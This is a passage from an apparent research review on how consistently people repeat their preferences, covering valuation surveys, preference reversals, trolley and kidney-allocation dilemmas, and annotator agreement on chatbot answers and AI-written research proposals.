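Respondents could also turn down both packages, but few did, so random answers in the same overall proportions would have matched at least 45% of the time. Kappa was therefore about 0.24 or lower. Here too the totals barely changed, and neither package's share fell by more than 3.3 percentage points. Eight attributes are a lot to weigh at once, and a single repeated choice cannot show whether respondents found those two packages almost equally appealing.

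People can answer more consistently when the task is easier. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* (Liang, Glover and Hawkins, 2026) compares two ways of asking people how important ten life values are, such as benevolence, security and power. About 100 people ranked all ten. About 100 others saw eleven shorter lists and picked the most and least important value in each, a method called best-worst scaling. Everyone did their task twice within minutes. Agreement between each person's two orderings, measured by Kendall's tau (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones), averaged 0.69 for best-worst scaling and 0.47 for ranking. A tau of 0.47 means roughly three-quarters of the pairs of values stayed in the same order.

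In the ranking task, values in the middle moved most. Sixth place changed 81% of the time, compared with 54% for first place. A middle value can move in either direction, which explains some of the difference, but people may also care about several middling values almost equally. Liang and colleagues attribute the advantage of best-worst scaling to the ease of spotting extremes. Averaging probably helps too, since each value appears in six lists and one slip has little effect on its final score. Best-worst scaling also took nearly twice as long.

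### Whether familiarity makes answers steadier

People gave unstable answers about both tooth cleaning and an obscure climate technology, but those studies differ too much in format and timing to isolate the effect of familiarity. A better test compares familiar and unfamiliar goods within one study. Stein and colleagues describe a study in which Ryan and San Miguel asked people to value a supermarket, a dental practice and a bowel cancer screening test three times, three weeks apart. The researchers expected preferences about the screening test, the least familiar of the three, to be the least settled, but they were, if anything, the most settled. Perhaps people can answer consistently about something new by applying a simple rule, such as favouring any test that might catch cancer early.

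Other studies compare people with more and less experience of the same good. *The Effects of Experience on Preference Uncertainty* (Czajkowski, Hanley and LaRiviere, 2013) models why experience should matter. In the model, people are unsure how much they value a good, such as a beach, and each visit gives them an imperfect clue. If their initial uncertainty is as large as the error in a single clue, the variance of their estimate falls to half its initial value after one visit and to a third after two. Their average valuation could rise or fall, because a visit can be better or worse than they expected.

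Two surveys tested a model's prediction that people choose less randomly as they gain experience with a good. One collected 557 responses from Scottish households about protecting birds of prey on moorland, and the other surveyed 558 beach visitors in Northern Ireland. In both, choices were less random among people who visited the moorland or beach more often. The published paper, *The effects of experience on preferences* (2014), calls this evidence strong but finds less convincing support for the model's other prediction, that experience makes people more alike in how predictable they are.

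LaRiviere and colleagues found the same pattern for knowledge of corals, which hardly anyone can visit. Respondents took an eight-question quiz before making their choices, and those who got seven or eight right chose less randomly. If a respondent who got fewer right would choose the better-scoring of two options 70% of the time, the fitted model predicts that one who got seven or eight right would choose it 79% of the time. The same calculation for the Northern Irish beaches gives only 72% for people with an above-average number of visits.

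These comparisons do not show that experience or knowledge causes steadier choices, because people who already care about the sea probably visit it and read about it more. The coral model also uses one set of tastes for everyone, so disagreement between people shows up as noise. High scorers may look more consistent only because they agreed more with one another. Czajkowski and colleagues allowed tastes to differ, so their result is better evidence that experience reduces noise.

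Respondents who knew more also gave higher valuations. High scorers would pay about $530 a year for the best coral protection on offer, and low scorers $188. This too may reflect prior interest, but an experiment in the survey avoided that problem by telling a randomly chosen half of the respondents their quiz scores before they made their choices. According to *The value of familiarity*, the published version of the study, learning their scores raised willingness to pay by $85 to $129 among well-informed people and had no such effect on the rest. A quiz score gives no new facts about coral, so people's confidence in their own knowledge seems to have affected their valuations. Learning their scores did not significantly change how random their choices were.

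On this evidence, unfamiliarity probably makes choices somewhat more random. It can also allow factors that have little to do with the good to shift average answers, though not in a predictable direction. The claim that people are less likely to repeat their answers about unfamiliar goods has surprisingly little direct support.

### Preference reversals

People can also contradict themselves in a way that has nothing to do with noise. In experiments published in 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people about pairs of bets like these:

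| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of winning $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of winning $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

Many people chose the safe bet over the long shot, but many of them asked more for the long shot when they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. For example, someone might choose the safe bet but ask $4 for it and $5 for the long shot, so their prices contradict their choice.

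In one experiment, 127 of 173 participants put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite contradiction was much rarer, so random slips probably don't explain the pattern, since they would tend to produce contradictions in both directions. Retesting might not reveal the problem, because a person could repeat every choice and price exactly and the two sets of answers would still conflict.

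In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic took such reversals as evidence that people construct their preferences, and argued that how a question is asked affects what they consider. When people name a price, they pay more attention to the amounts of money, which favours the long shot, while when they choose, they give more weight to the chance of winning. This resembles Zaller and Feldman's account of political answers, except that here the response format, rather than an earlier question, makes some considerations more prominent.

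Valuation surveys show signs of the same thing. Braun and colleagues' two samples had almost identical opinions of solar radiation management, but average willingness to pay was €44 when people gave one amount and €89 when they gave a range. The dental patients seem to have favored round numbers, since 28% chose £20 and only 6% chose £17.50, even though £17.50 was roughly what patients in England paid.

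The method sometimes matters less than the wording. In another of Liang and colleagues' experiments, people ordered the ten life values once by ranking and once by best-worst scaling. When the wording stayed the same, the two orders agreed well, with an average tau of 0.75. When the labels changed, for example from "benevolence" to "helpful, honest, forgiving", tau was only 0.31 for people who ranked twice and 0.41 for those who used best-worst scaling twice. Some of them probably took the new labels to mean something different, so the low agreement may reflect ambiguity as much as people constructing their preferences as they answered.

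A common reply to Slovic is that such experiments test people before their preferences have settled, since few people have ever had to price a gamble. Steve Hoeffler and Dan Ariely argued in *Constructing Stable Preferences* (1999) that people may construct preferences when a subject is new to them, but that these preferences become stable with experience, including experience of making choices. Shiell and colleagues' health-state study offers some support, since individual answers varied less as the interviews went on. Yet a booklet that encouraged some participants to reflect on their answers between interviews had no detectable effect.

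People's answers may settle because they have discovered a value they held all along, as Czajkowski and colleagues' model assumes, or because they constructed an answer from the wording of the first survey, remembered it, and kept giving it out of habit. Researchers could test between these explanations by giving groups different initial wordings and then the same experience of the good. If people are discovering their values, the groups' answers should converge. If the groups settle on different amounts, each person's answers may be perfectly repeatable and still depend on the wording they saw first.

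## Moral choices repeated over two weeks: trolley dilemmas and kidney allocation

People expect moral judgments to be more stable than tastes. They would expect a friend who condemned capital punishment on Monday and accepted it on Tuesday to explain the change, but not a friend who ordered pasta one day and pizza the next. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, point out that philosophers also rely on this stability, because they often test moral theories against judgments about particular cases. If those judgments change from week to week for no reason, they are poor evidence for any theory.

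### One life against five

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used six sacrificial dilemmas, imaginary situations in which someone can save five people by causing the death of one. In one dilemma, poisonous gas is leaking into a room with five workers, and a visitor can push a switch that diverts it into a room with one. In another, a surgeon can kill a healthy patient during a routine operation and use the organs to save five others. The texts of the dilemmas appear in Rehren (2020), *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, a master's thesis from the same project.

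Participants, nearly all of them British, rated each act from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), with 4 labelled "neither". They rated the acts again 6 to 8 days later, with only the characters' names changed. The researchers recruited 461 people, of whom 288 completed both rounds and passed the attention checks.

On average, 14% of people switched sides of the scale, ranging from 8% in the surgeon dilemma to 20% in the gas leak dilemma. Another 11% moved to or from "neither", so about three-quarters gave the same verdict both times.

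The reversals were spread across many people. If everyone had the same 14% chance of reversing on each dilemma, about 40% of people would reverse on none of the six, 40% on one and 20% on two or more. The actual figures were 46%, 33% and 21%. This fits Kiley's finding that people who are consistent on one survey question are hardly more likely to be consistent on another.

The reversals were also large, averaging 3.6 points, enough to go from a 2 to a 5 or 6. They were rarest in the surgeon case, where they averaged 4.6 points, and some of the people who reversed there may have mixed up the two ends of the scale.

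Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested several explanations, including that these dilemmas are unusually hard because they set two duties against each other. The correlation between first and second ratings was 0.66, which counts against that explanation because it is well within the range other researchers have found for questionnaires about general moral principles (0.46 to 0.82). Rehren had expected the dilemmas to be less stable than such questionnaires and found them about as stable. The comparison is loose because the studies used different scales and different intervals between ratings.

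Another possibility is that people felt surer the second time. In that case, ratings that changed without changing sides should mostly have moved towards the ends of the scale, but only 45% of them did.

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether people had changed their minds for a reason, which would be no cause for concern. They argued that a reasoned change should last, so they invited everyone back for a third round and analysed the answers of 241 people. The odds of reversing a verdict in the third round were about five times as high for people who had already reversed it between the first two rounds as for those who had not. The researchers concluded that changes did not generally persist.

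Some of the changes probably lasted at least a week. Only 12% of verdicts reversed between the second and third rounds, so even with five times the odds of reversing again, only about a third of the people who had reversed once would have gone back. If each verdict had been a fresh draw from a fixed leaning, about half of those who took a side in the third round should have gone back.

It is unclear whether reasoning caused the reversals. About 16% of participants said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind, and these people accounted for 19% of the reversals between the first two rounds. Scores on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking did not predict who reversed.

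In other settings, the more people base an attitude on morality, the more stable it seems to be. Luttrell and Togans (2021) found this across five studies and 19 topics, even after controlling for how certain people felt and how much they knew. This is compatible with the dilemma results, because someone can firmly believe both that killing is wrong and that five deaths are worse than one, and still give different verdicts on different occasions when these convictions conflict.

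### The same kidney patients, up to twenty times

When a person reverses a verdict once, it is unclear which verdict, if either, they usually give. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) therefore repeated the same questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. For each question, participants read about two imaginary patients and chose which should receive the only available kidney. Researchers have proposed using such answers to build public values into software that helps allocate kidneys, but they normally ask each person only once.

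Each session contained 60 pairs of patients. Most were random combinations of features, but the same six pairs appeared in every session, once each in the first study and twice each in the second. The researchers changed the order of the patients and their features to make the repeats harder to recognise. They intended three of the six pairs to be uncontroversial and three controversial. The table shows one of each from the second study.

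| | Uncontroversial: patient A | Uncontroversial: patient B | Controversial: patient A | Controversial: patient B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 20 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Years on waiting list | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly work hours afterwards | 30 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Normal | Overweight | Underweight | Obese |
| Share of all answers | 99.2% | 0.8% | 52.9% | 47.1% |

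The second study analysed 52 people. Their response stability (how often they gave their usual answer) averaged 99.0% to 99.6% on the three uncontroversial pairs and 85.8% to 87.9% on the three controversial ones.

In the first study, which analysed 19 people, two of the pairs meant to be controversial were not, with about 92% of answers favouring the same patient. Stability on those pairs was 94% to 95%. The third pair divided people 59% to 41%, and stability on it was 90%.

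Retest agreement on the controversial pairs was lower, at about 80%, judging by the averages and the spread between individuals in the second study. People changed their choice in about one case in five, compared with one in seven for the sacrificial dilemmas. However, they could answer "neither" to the dilemmas but had to choose between the kidney patients.

Some participants always made the same choice on a controversial pair, while others were close to 50% stable. Only 5 of the 52 were perfectly stable on all six pairs. Misclicks probably explain little of this instability. Participants in the second study saw a confirmation window after each choice, and on the repeated pairs they went back to change their choice less than 2% of the time.

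The near-even split on the controversial pair in the table does not mean that each person was torn. Most people had a usual answer, and their usual answers differed. (As Saravanan and colleagues prove, subtracting the disagreement within people from the disagreement between them isolates the persistent part.)

### Haste, complexity and close calls

Boerstler and colleagues considered three possible causes of the instability. One was that people answered too quickly, but slower answers were no more stable. Average stability in the second study was 93.1% across all answers to the repeated pairs and 92.1% across those that took at least nine seconds. On the controversial pairs, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice. For the controversial pair in the table, those answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 seconds for the rest.

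Stability was 99% on one pair in the table and 86% on the other, even though the patients in both pairs differ in all five features. People might lose track when two patients differ in many ways, but that wouldn't explain the gap between these pairs.

An explanation based on close calls fits the results better. To measure how close a choice between two patients was for a particular person, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model to estimate how much weight that person gave each feature. A patient's priority score is the sum of their features, each multiplied by its weight. The smaller the difference between the two patients' scores, the closer the call.

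Suppose someone gives 0.1 points for each year of life gained, 0.6 for each dependent and 0.2 for each year of waiting, and ignores everything else. The scores for the controversial pair are then:

Patient A: 10 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.2 = 2.6

Patient B: 20 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.2 = 2.6

This person has no basis for choosing, so they should waver. In the uncontroversial pair, the same weights give 4.2 for patient A and 1.1 for patient B, so the person should pick A nearly every time. The researchers also rescaled each person's weights to the same overall size, because otherwise people who answer erratically would get small weights and seem to find every pair close.

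On the controversial pairs, the correlation between the score difference and stability was 0.43, so people wavered more between patients they valued about equally. Part of this correlation may result from how the scores were estimated. The researchers estimated the weights from each person's answers to all the pairs, including the repeated pairs, which made up a fifth of the questions in the second study. If someone divided their answers evenly between two patients, those answers would pull the patients' estimated scores together.

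In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025), 20 Americans explained their choices on two of the controversial pairs, including the one in the table. One participant, after some indecision, chose patient B for the extra years of life. Another chose A because of the dependent but expected to lose sleep over it. A third thought the pros and cons cancelled out and chose whoever had waited longer. These three participants each settled a near-tie with a single feature, and someone who relied on a different feature on another day could easily choose the other patient.

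Four of the 20 interviewees changed their minds as they talked about whether a feature mattered at all. One had said that work hours should not count, then began to treat them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgments, and some wanted information that the descriptions left out, such as whether one patient's need was more urgent. A person who fills such gaps differently on different days may give different answers without changing any principle. These explanations resemble those of Zaller and Feldman's schoolteacher, who had a reason for each of two contradictory answers about government spending.

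### People compared with themselves and with others

Because the six repeated pairs were only a small part of what people answered, Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate predictive model on each person's answers from each session. They then checked how often two of these models agreed across all 5.76 million possible pairs of patients in the second study. Agreement between models from the same person's sessions measures model stability, the extent to which the person seems to follow the same rule each time. Response stability covers only the repeated pairs.

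| Models compared | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Two sessions by the same person | 79.6% |
| Two different people | 73.4% |
| Two sessions by an imaginary judge with a fixed rule | 88.6% |

The imaginary judge always gave the kidney to whoever had waited longest, breaking ties by dependents, then by years of life gained, and so on. Models trained on the judge's answers still disagreed 11% of the time, because 60 answers are too few to determine even a fixed rule.

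The researchers were surprised that people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with others, but their comparison understates the difference. To compare two people, they trained each model on all of a person's sessions, up to 600 answers. To compare one person's sessions, they trained each model on a single session of 60 answers. The smaller samples lower only people's measured agreement with themselves. A fairer test would use one session per model in both cases.

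They also took the fact that people fell short of the imaginary judge as evidence that people changed how they decided between sessions. That may be right, but a person who kept the same rule and sometimes misapplied it would also fall short, because each random error slightly changes the model trained on that session.

### More people and more tradeoffs

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar experiment with many more people. They described each patient by eight features, including drinking, past violent crimes and the chance that the patient's body would reject the kidney. Participants again judged 60 pairs per session, including six that appeared twice in every session. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart.

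The researchers designed the six repeated pairs to vary in difficulty. In the two easiest, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the next two, two features favoured each patient and the other four were equal, and in the last two, four features favoured each. (The values that participants saw depart slightly from this plan, with one easy pair split six to two and one hard pair five to three.)

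Response stability, the average share of answers that matched the person's usual choice, ranged from 80% to 94% depending on the pair. It was clearly higher on the two easiest pairs than on the other four. The true figures are probably somewhat lower, because people who completed only three sessions saw each pair just six times, and so few repetitions overstate stability.

People's answers were also less stable on pairs where the two options were closer for them, by a measure much like the one in the earlier study. The researchers estimated each person's weights only from pairs that did not repeat, which avoids the earlier study's built-in correlation. But their formula does not rescale the weights, so all pairs would look close for someone who answered at random. Because both studies found the link between closeness and instability, and each avoids the other's main weakness, the evidence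 for it is fairly convincing.

Keswani and colleagues also found that people who weighed more features were less stable, and so, to a lesser degree, were people who took longer. They argued that these patterns show the instability is not just random noise. But noise can depend on the question, and in the Bradley-Terry model it is greatest when the two options are close in value.

There was also some sign of change over time. The further apart two of a person's sessions were, the less the models from those sessions agreed, although the correlation was only −0.12. Random errors around a fixed rule would not produce such a decline.

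### Four kinds of participant

To look for different patterns of change, the researchers divided participants at the median on response stability and again on model stability.

| Answers | Models | People | Pattern across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Began with a fairly simple rule and relied increasingly on one feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with a more complex rule, then simplified it in the same way |
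| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features and kept changing their weights |

Dividing people at the median labels about half of them "unstable", however consistent the group is as a whole. The measure of model stability also adds up each person's agreement between consecutive sessions. Unless the researchers corrected for missing sessions, someone who completed three would score lower than an equally consistent person who completed five.

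The evidence that the last group kept changing its weights is also weaker than it looks. The correlation between session number and the amount of change was 0.74, but the amount of change is a running total of squared differences, which cannot fall. Random variation in the estimated weights would also make it rise. The comparison with the other groups, whose totals rose less, is more informative.

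AI models predicted some groups' choices better than others'. When the researchers trained models on each person separately, the error rate was about 16 percentage points higher for the group with unstable answers and models than for the group with stable ones. The difference was 5 points with GPT-2, an older language model that the researchers trained on half of everybody's answers, but GPT-2 made more errors than the individual models for every group.

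Some of the extra error is unavoidable, since even a model that always predicts a person's usual choice will miss the exceptions. Errors that grow over time are better evidence that preferences changed. The researchers trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. For the least stable group, the error rate rose significantly over time in three of the four tests. The rise was modest. For models trained on the first session, it was at most about three percentage points per tenfold increase in the number of questions since training.

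### Changed minds and tired ones

Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes in moral preference, such as those that come from further reflection on the cases or a new value, from arbitrary changes caused by fatigue or wandering attention. They argue that an AI system should follow only the legitimate changes, but they cannot tell the two kinds apart from their data.

A participant might weigh life expectancy, dependents, waiting time and drinking in the first session, but go by life expectancy alone by the fourth. After judging more than 180 pairs, the participant may have decided that only years of life really matter, which would fit Hoeffler and Ariely's argument that preferences settle with experience. Or the participant may be bored and want to finish the remaining pairs quickly. The recorded choices would be the same in both cases, and so would any model trained on them.

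High response stability can also come from a shortcut. A rule based on one feature is easy to apply consistently, so a tired participant who relies on such a rule could be among the most stable people in the sample. A developer who kept only the most consistent participants might therefore select for people who use shortcuts.

People who completed all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced their decisions. In the two groups with stable answers, people reported relying on more features than their choices reflected. That fits a shortcut slightly better than a settled conviction, since someone who had decided that only life expectancy mattered would presumably have said so. But only 132 people completed all five sessions, the difference between groups was barely significant, and people often misjudge what influenced them.

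The unstable participants are just as hard to interpret. They may not have formed a view yet, and more questions could help. They may prefer to judge each case on its merits, and for them the researchers suggest pointing out where their answers conflict. Or they may have answered carelessly. Participants whose answers and models were both unstable responded faster on average than those with unstable answers but stable models, but this doesn't show that they were careless.

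The researchers conclude that choices alone are not enough and that people should also give their reasons. Having people judge ten pairs at a time instead of 60 could also help, because it should largely eliminate fatigue while leaving settled views in place.

### Hard questions and new ones

Hardly any of the participants can have decided who should receive a kidney before, so all the pairs were unfamiliar. Stability was still about 99% on some pairs and 86% on others. The differences came from how close the choice was and how many considerations favored each option. These results therefore do not show that people answer unfamiliar questions inconsistently. If anything, the 99% shows that people can answer a new kind of question very consistently when one option is better in most of the ways they care about.

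Testing the effect of novelty would require pairs that are equally close for people with different amounts of experience, such as transplant doctors and members of the public. In the sacrificial dilemmas, reversals fell from 14% between the first two rounds to 12% between the last two, and the correlation between ratings rose from 0.66 to 0.74. Practice could explain this, but people may also have remembered their earlier ratings, and some of the less careful participants may have dropped out.

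Many participants left the kidney studies too. Boerstler and colleagues recruited 112 people across their two studies and analysed data from 71. Keswani and colleagues had 1,410 participants but analysed only the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. It is uncertain which way this biases the results. Those who remained were probably more attentive, which would make the published figures too high for the public as a whole, but they also had more time to become bored, which could have the opposite effect.

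All the participants judged imaginary patients, so their answers had no real consequences. Doctors making real decisions might be more consistent because they have thought about such cases before, or less consistent because they know how much a list of features leaves out.

The kidney surveys also forced respondents to choose between two patients. Boerstler and colleagues note that some of the instability may therefore come from people who were indifferent and never changed their view. The choice would still matter to the patients, so software trained on such answers would need to detect ties and break them fairly.

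## Comparing AI answers: how often annotators agree with one another and why they differ

Most annotators who compare chatbot answers judge each pair only once, so the evidence is mainly about agreement between people. In 2022, the AI company Anthropic described a dataset in which crowdworkers compared two chatbot answers for helpfulness or harmlessness and chose one. When Anthropic's researchers judged such pairs, they picked the same answer as the crowdworkers about 63% of the time. With two options and no ties, guessing would have produced 50% agreement.

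More recent agreement figures are not clearly higher. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) released the individual judgments behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair of answers and could call either one significantly or slightly better, or call it a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked experts to score proposals for AI safety research, also from 1 to 5.

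| Material | Judges compared | Options | Agreement | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers, Anthropic (2022) | Researcher and crowdworker | Two, no ties | 63% | 50% |
| AI-written research reports (2026) | Two experts | Two, no ties | 71% | 50% |
| Research proposals, TASTE (2026) | Two experts | Scores from 1 to 5, ties left out | 53% | 50% |
| Chatbot answers, MultiPref | Two annotators | Five, including a tie | Weighted kappa 0.268 | 0 |
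| Chatbot answers, HelpSteer2 | Two annotators | Difference between two ratings, ties allowed | Weighted kappa 0.389 | 0 |

Weighted kappa penalises disagreements by the square of their size, so on a five-step scale a complete reversal counts 16 times as much as a one-step difference. A weighted kappa can't be converted exactly to percent agreement. As a rough guide, if annotators chose between two options and used each equally often, an ordinary kappa of 0.268 would mean 63% agreement, and 0.389 would mean 69%.

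### What divides annotators

Zhang and colleagues call preferences "diverging" if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. They found diverging preferences in 39% of the answer pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2.

Noise alone could produce a large share of such pairs. If everyone leaned towards the same answer and picked it 86% of the time, about the stability found on the controversial kidney pairs, four annotators would be unanimous 0.86⁴ + 0.14⁴ = 55% of the time. The other 45% of pairs would look divided. Allowing ties and requiring one significant preference would lower the 45% by an unknown amount. Noise is a less likely explanation for the 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs that had significant preferences on both sides.

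The researchers read 100 pairs from each dataset on which annotators had disagreed, and developed a list of ten causes of disagreement in four classes. Three of the researchers then labelled another 50 pairs from each dataset. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a pair could have several causes.

| Class | Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one chatbot describes itself as a server and the other imitates a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
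| Style | Length | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | Two types of Chinese hot pot, compared point by point or in separate sections | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the manner of the poem "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | Schrödinger's cat explained with or without the Copenhagen interpretation | 10% | 10% |
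| Refusals | Safety | Acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet: a list of some, or a statement that there are none | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capability | A garbled sum ("Three x 9 minus s3v3n"), attempted or declared impossible | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, or a refusal to help | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | A question presuming that Latinos are privileged, met with a general remark about privilege or a correction | 20% | 0% |
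| Errors | Mistakes in an answer | A method for finding prime numbers, offered in reply to a different problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences and not from annotators' mistakes. Their examples show that reasonable people could disagree about many of these pairs, but it is less certain that this is why the annotators disagreed. The researchers inferred the causes from the text of the answers, and they often differed about which causes applied (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). The text would not show whether an annotator had clicked on the wrong answer, so the researchers could have attributed a disagreement caused only by a mistaken click to "length".

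The list also covers only pairs on which annotators disagreed. Chatbot answers often differ in length, so without the same labels for pairs on which annotators agreed, it is hard to know whether length differences are more common when people disagree. Even a real difference of opinion about length may not last. The same person might prefer the 53-word answer about necklaces when tired and the 356-word answer when shopping for a necklace.

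The "errors" class refers to mistakes in the chatbot's answers, not mistakes by the annotators. Some annotators missed these mistakes or thought them unimportant.

### What models learn from divided pairs

A reward model trained on every annotator's choice should give two answers similar scores when people are evenly split. Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models to see whether this happens. For one trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings, the average gap between the two answers' scores was 1.57 where annotators agreed on a winner, 0.86 where most of them saw a tie, and 1.22 where they were divided. On the most sharply divided pairs the gap was 1.34, so the model scored them more like clear wins than ties.

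Training on each annotator's judgment separately did not solve the problem, probably because a reward model learns general patterns across many pairs. If two-thirds of people like detailed answers, the model learns to score detail highly, and it may do so just as confidently on a pair where people disagree about the detail.

The researchers then tested whether models could identify pairs of answers that sharply divided annotators. They measured how often a model ranked a random sharply divisive pair as more contested than a random pair that wasn't sharply divisive, so guessing would score 50%. Standard reward models scored between 40% and 49%. New models that predicted a range of reactions to each answer, instead of a single score, did better. The best reached 62% on MultiPref and 65% on HelpSteer2.

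Predicting a range of ratings helps because an answer that everyone rates 3 has the same average as one that half the annotators rate 1 and half rate 5. But the range still combines noise with lasting disagreement.

Developers also use language models as judges, for example to compare a new chatbot with an older one. Zhang and colleagues measured how often such a judge picked a winner instead of a tie.

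| Annotators' view of the pair | Judge declared a winner, MultiPref | Judge declared a winner, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Divided | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Divided, with significant preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

Picking a winner can be reasonable even when annotators are divided, for example when three out of four prefer the same answer. It does more harm when the judge consistently takes one side of a policy question. On divided pairs in which one answer complied with a sensitive request and the other refused, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18% of the time. A chatbot deliberately built to be cautious would get a low score for a design decision on which people disagree.

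### Ambiguous, sensitive and unfamiliar requests

The best test of whether ambiguity lowers agreement would be to calculate agreement separately for routine, ambiguous and sensitive requests in one dataset. Zhang and colleagues did something close to this with WildBench, a benchmark built from real requests to chatbots. They used one of their models to predict which requests would produce answers that some people rate 1 and others rate 5, then read the 50 it ranked most divisive. In 21 of them the disagreement was over whether to comply or refuse, and in 8 the request was underspecified.

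Those two kinds of request probably make up much less than 58% of what people ask chatbots, which suggests that they divide people more than routine requests do. However, the researchers did not read a comparison sample, and the ranking came from a model's predictions instead of new human judgments.

Comparing the two datasets supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. MultiPref includes requests meant to provoke harmful answers, and it has a larger share of divided pairs than HelpSteer2. Disagreements over safety and over two kinds of refusal appeared only in MultiPref. But MultiPref's annotators compared answers directly while HelpSteer2's rated them one at a time, and the two projects recruited different people. These differences could also have affected how often annotators disagreed.

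Annotators can agree closely on safety-related material. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) tests how AI systems that control robots respond to hazards. Two experts checked whether each response identified the source of the risk, chose an acceptable next action, and asked the right clarifying question or respected the right safety constraints. Their kappas on these yes-or-no checks were between 0.97 and 1.00. The experts did not have to decide which of two responses they preferred overall, or how much of a robot's usefulness to give up for caution. Agreement seems to depend at least as much on the question annotators are asked as on the subject.

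### Experts judging new research ideas

TASTE examines judgments about unfamiliar material. Baig and colleagues used an AI model to write 135 proposals for AI safety research, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 ("typical LLM idea") to 5 (the level of a full-time researcher) and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong.

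Four researchers judged each set of three proposals. They worked alone first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each person's preferences only with those of the two researchers in the other pair, so that persuasion between partners would not raise the agreement figure.

Before discussion, agreement was 53%, barely better than a coin flip. Novelty may be part of the reason, since nobody had carried out the projects and the experts had to guess what they would find. But many of the comparisons must also have been close, because all the proposals came from the same AI system, which had already discarded its weaker ideas, and 72% of all scores were a 2 or a 3. As with the kidney patients, material can be new without being hard to judge. This study did not include familiar proposals of similar quality for comparison.

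Limited time may also have contributed to disagreement. The schedule gave annotators about six minutes to score each proposal individually and four to discuss it. A commenter on a LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion.

The recorded discussions give better evidence about causes than Zhang and colleagues had, because the researchers explained themselves. An AI model sorted 129 disagreements by their main reason:

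| Main reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as whether a technique would work | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

In one case, a researcher favoured a proposal as a simple and necessary first step, while a colleague thought it lacked novelty. They understood each other and still disagreed. If both would give the same answer again, this is a disagreement about values, which accounts for about a fifth of the cases. Disagreements about facts were more common, counting both differences in expectations and differences in knowledge of earlier work. Evidence could in principle settle these. Misreadings accounted for another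 sixth of the cases, even among experts.

Low agreement also makes it hard to learn anything from the totals. In a separate exercise without discussion or confidence ratings, researchers compared AI-written proposals with human-written ones and preferred each about half the time. They also agreed with one another only about half the time. Baig and colleagues attributed the even split mostly to noise, so it is weak evidence that the proposals were equally good.

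### How choosing clear cases raises agreement

The published TASTE benchmark, a set of 92 pairs for testing AI models, has an estimated human agreement of 77%. Agreement rose from 53% mostly because the benchmark keeps the pairs with the clearest preferences.

| Preferences kept (three proposals for the same question) | Agreement | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 328 |
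| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% | 70 |
| All, after discussion | 49% | 285 |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 58 |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% | 18 |

Discussion did not increase overall agreement with the researchers in the other pair, which went from 53% to 49%. Agreement on strongly held preferences rose from 59% to 68%, so discussion may have helped people recognise which of their opinions were well founded. With only 58 and 70 comparisons, though, this increase could easily be due to chance.

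Only 18 comparisons passed every filter, so Baig and colleagues added pairs of proposals written for different questions. Often nobody outside the original discussion had scored both proposals in such a pair. The 77% agreement is therefore an estimate for the case where one researcher scores the first proposal, another scores the second, and the higher score wins. It covers 85 of the 92 pairs, because the other seven produced ties. On the 50 pairs where a researcher outside the original discussion had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

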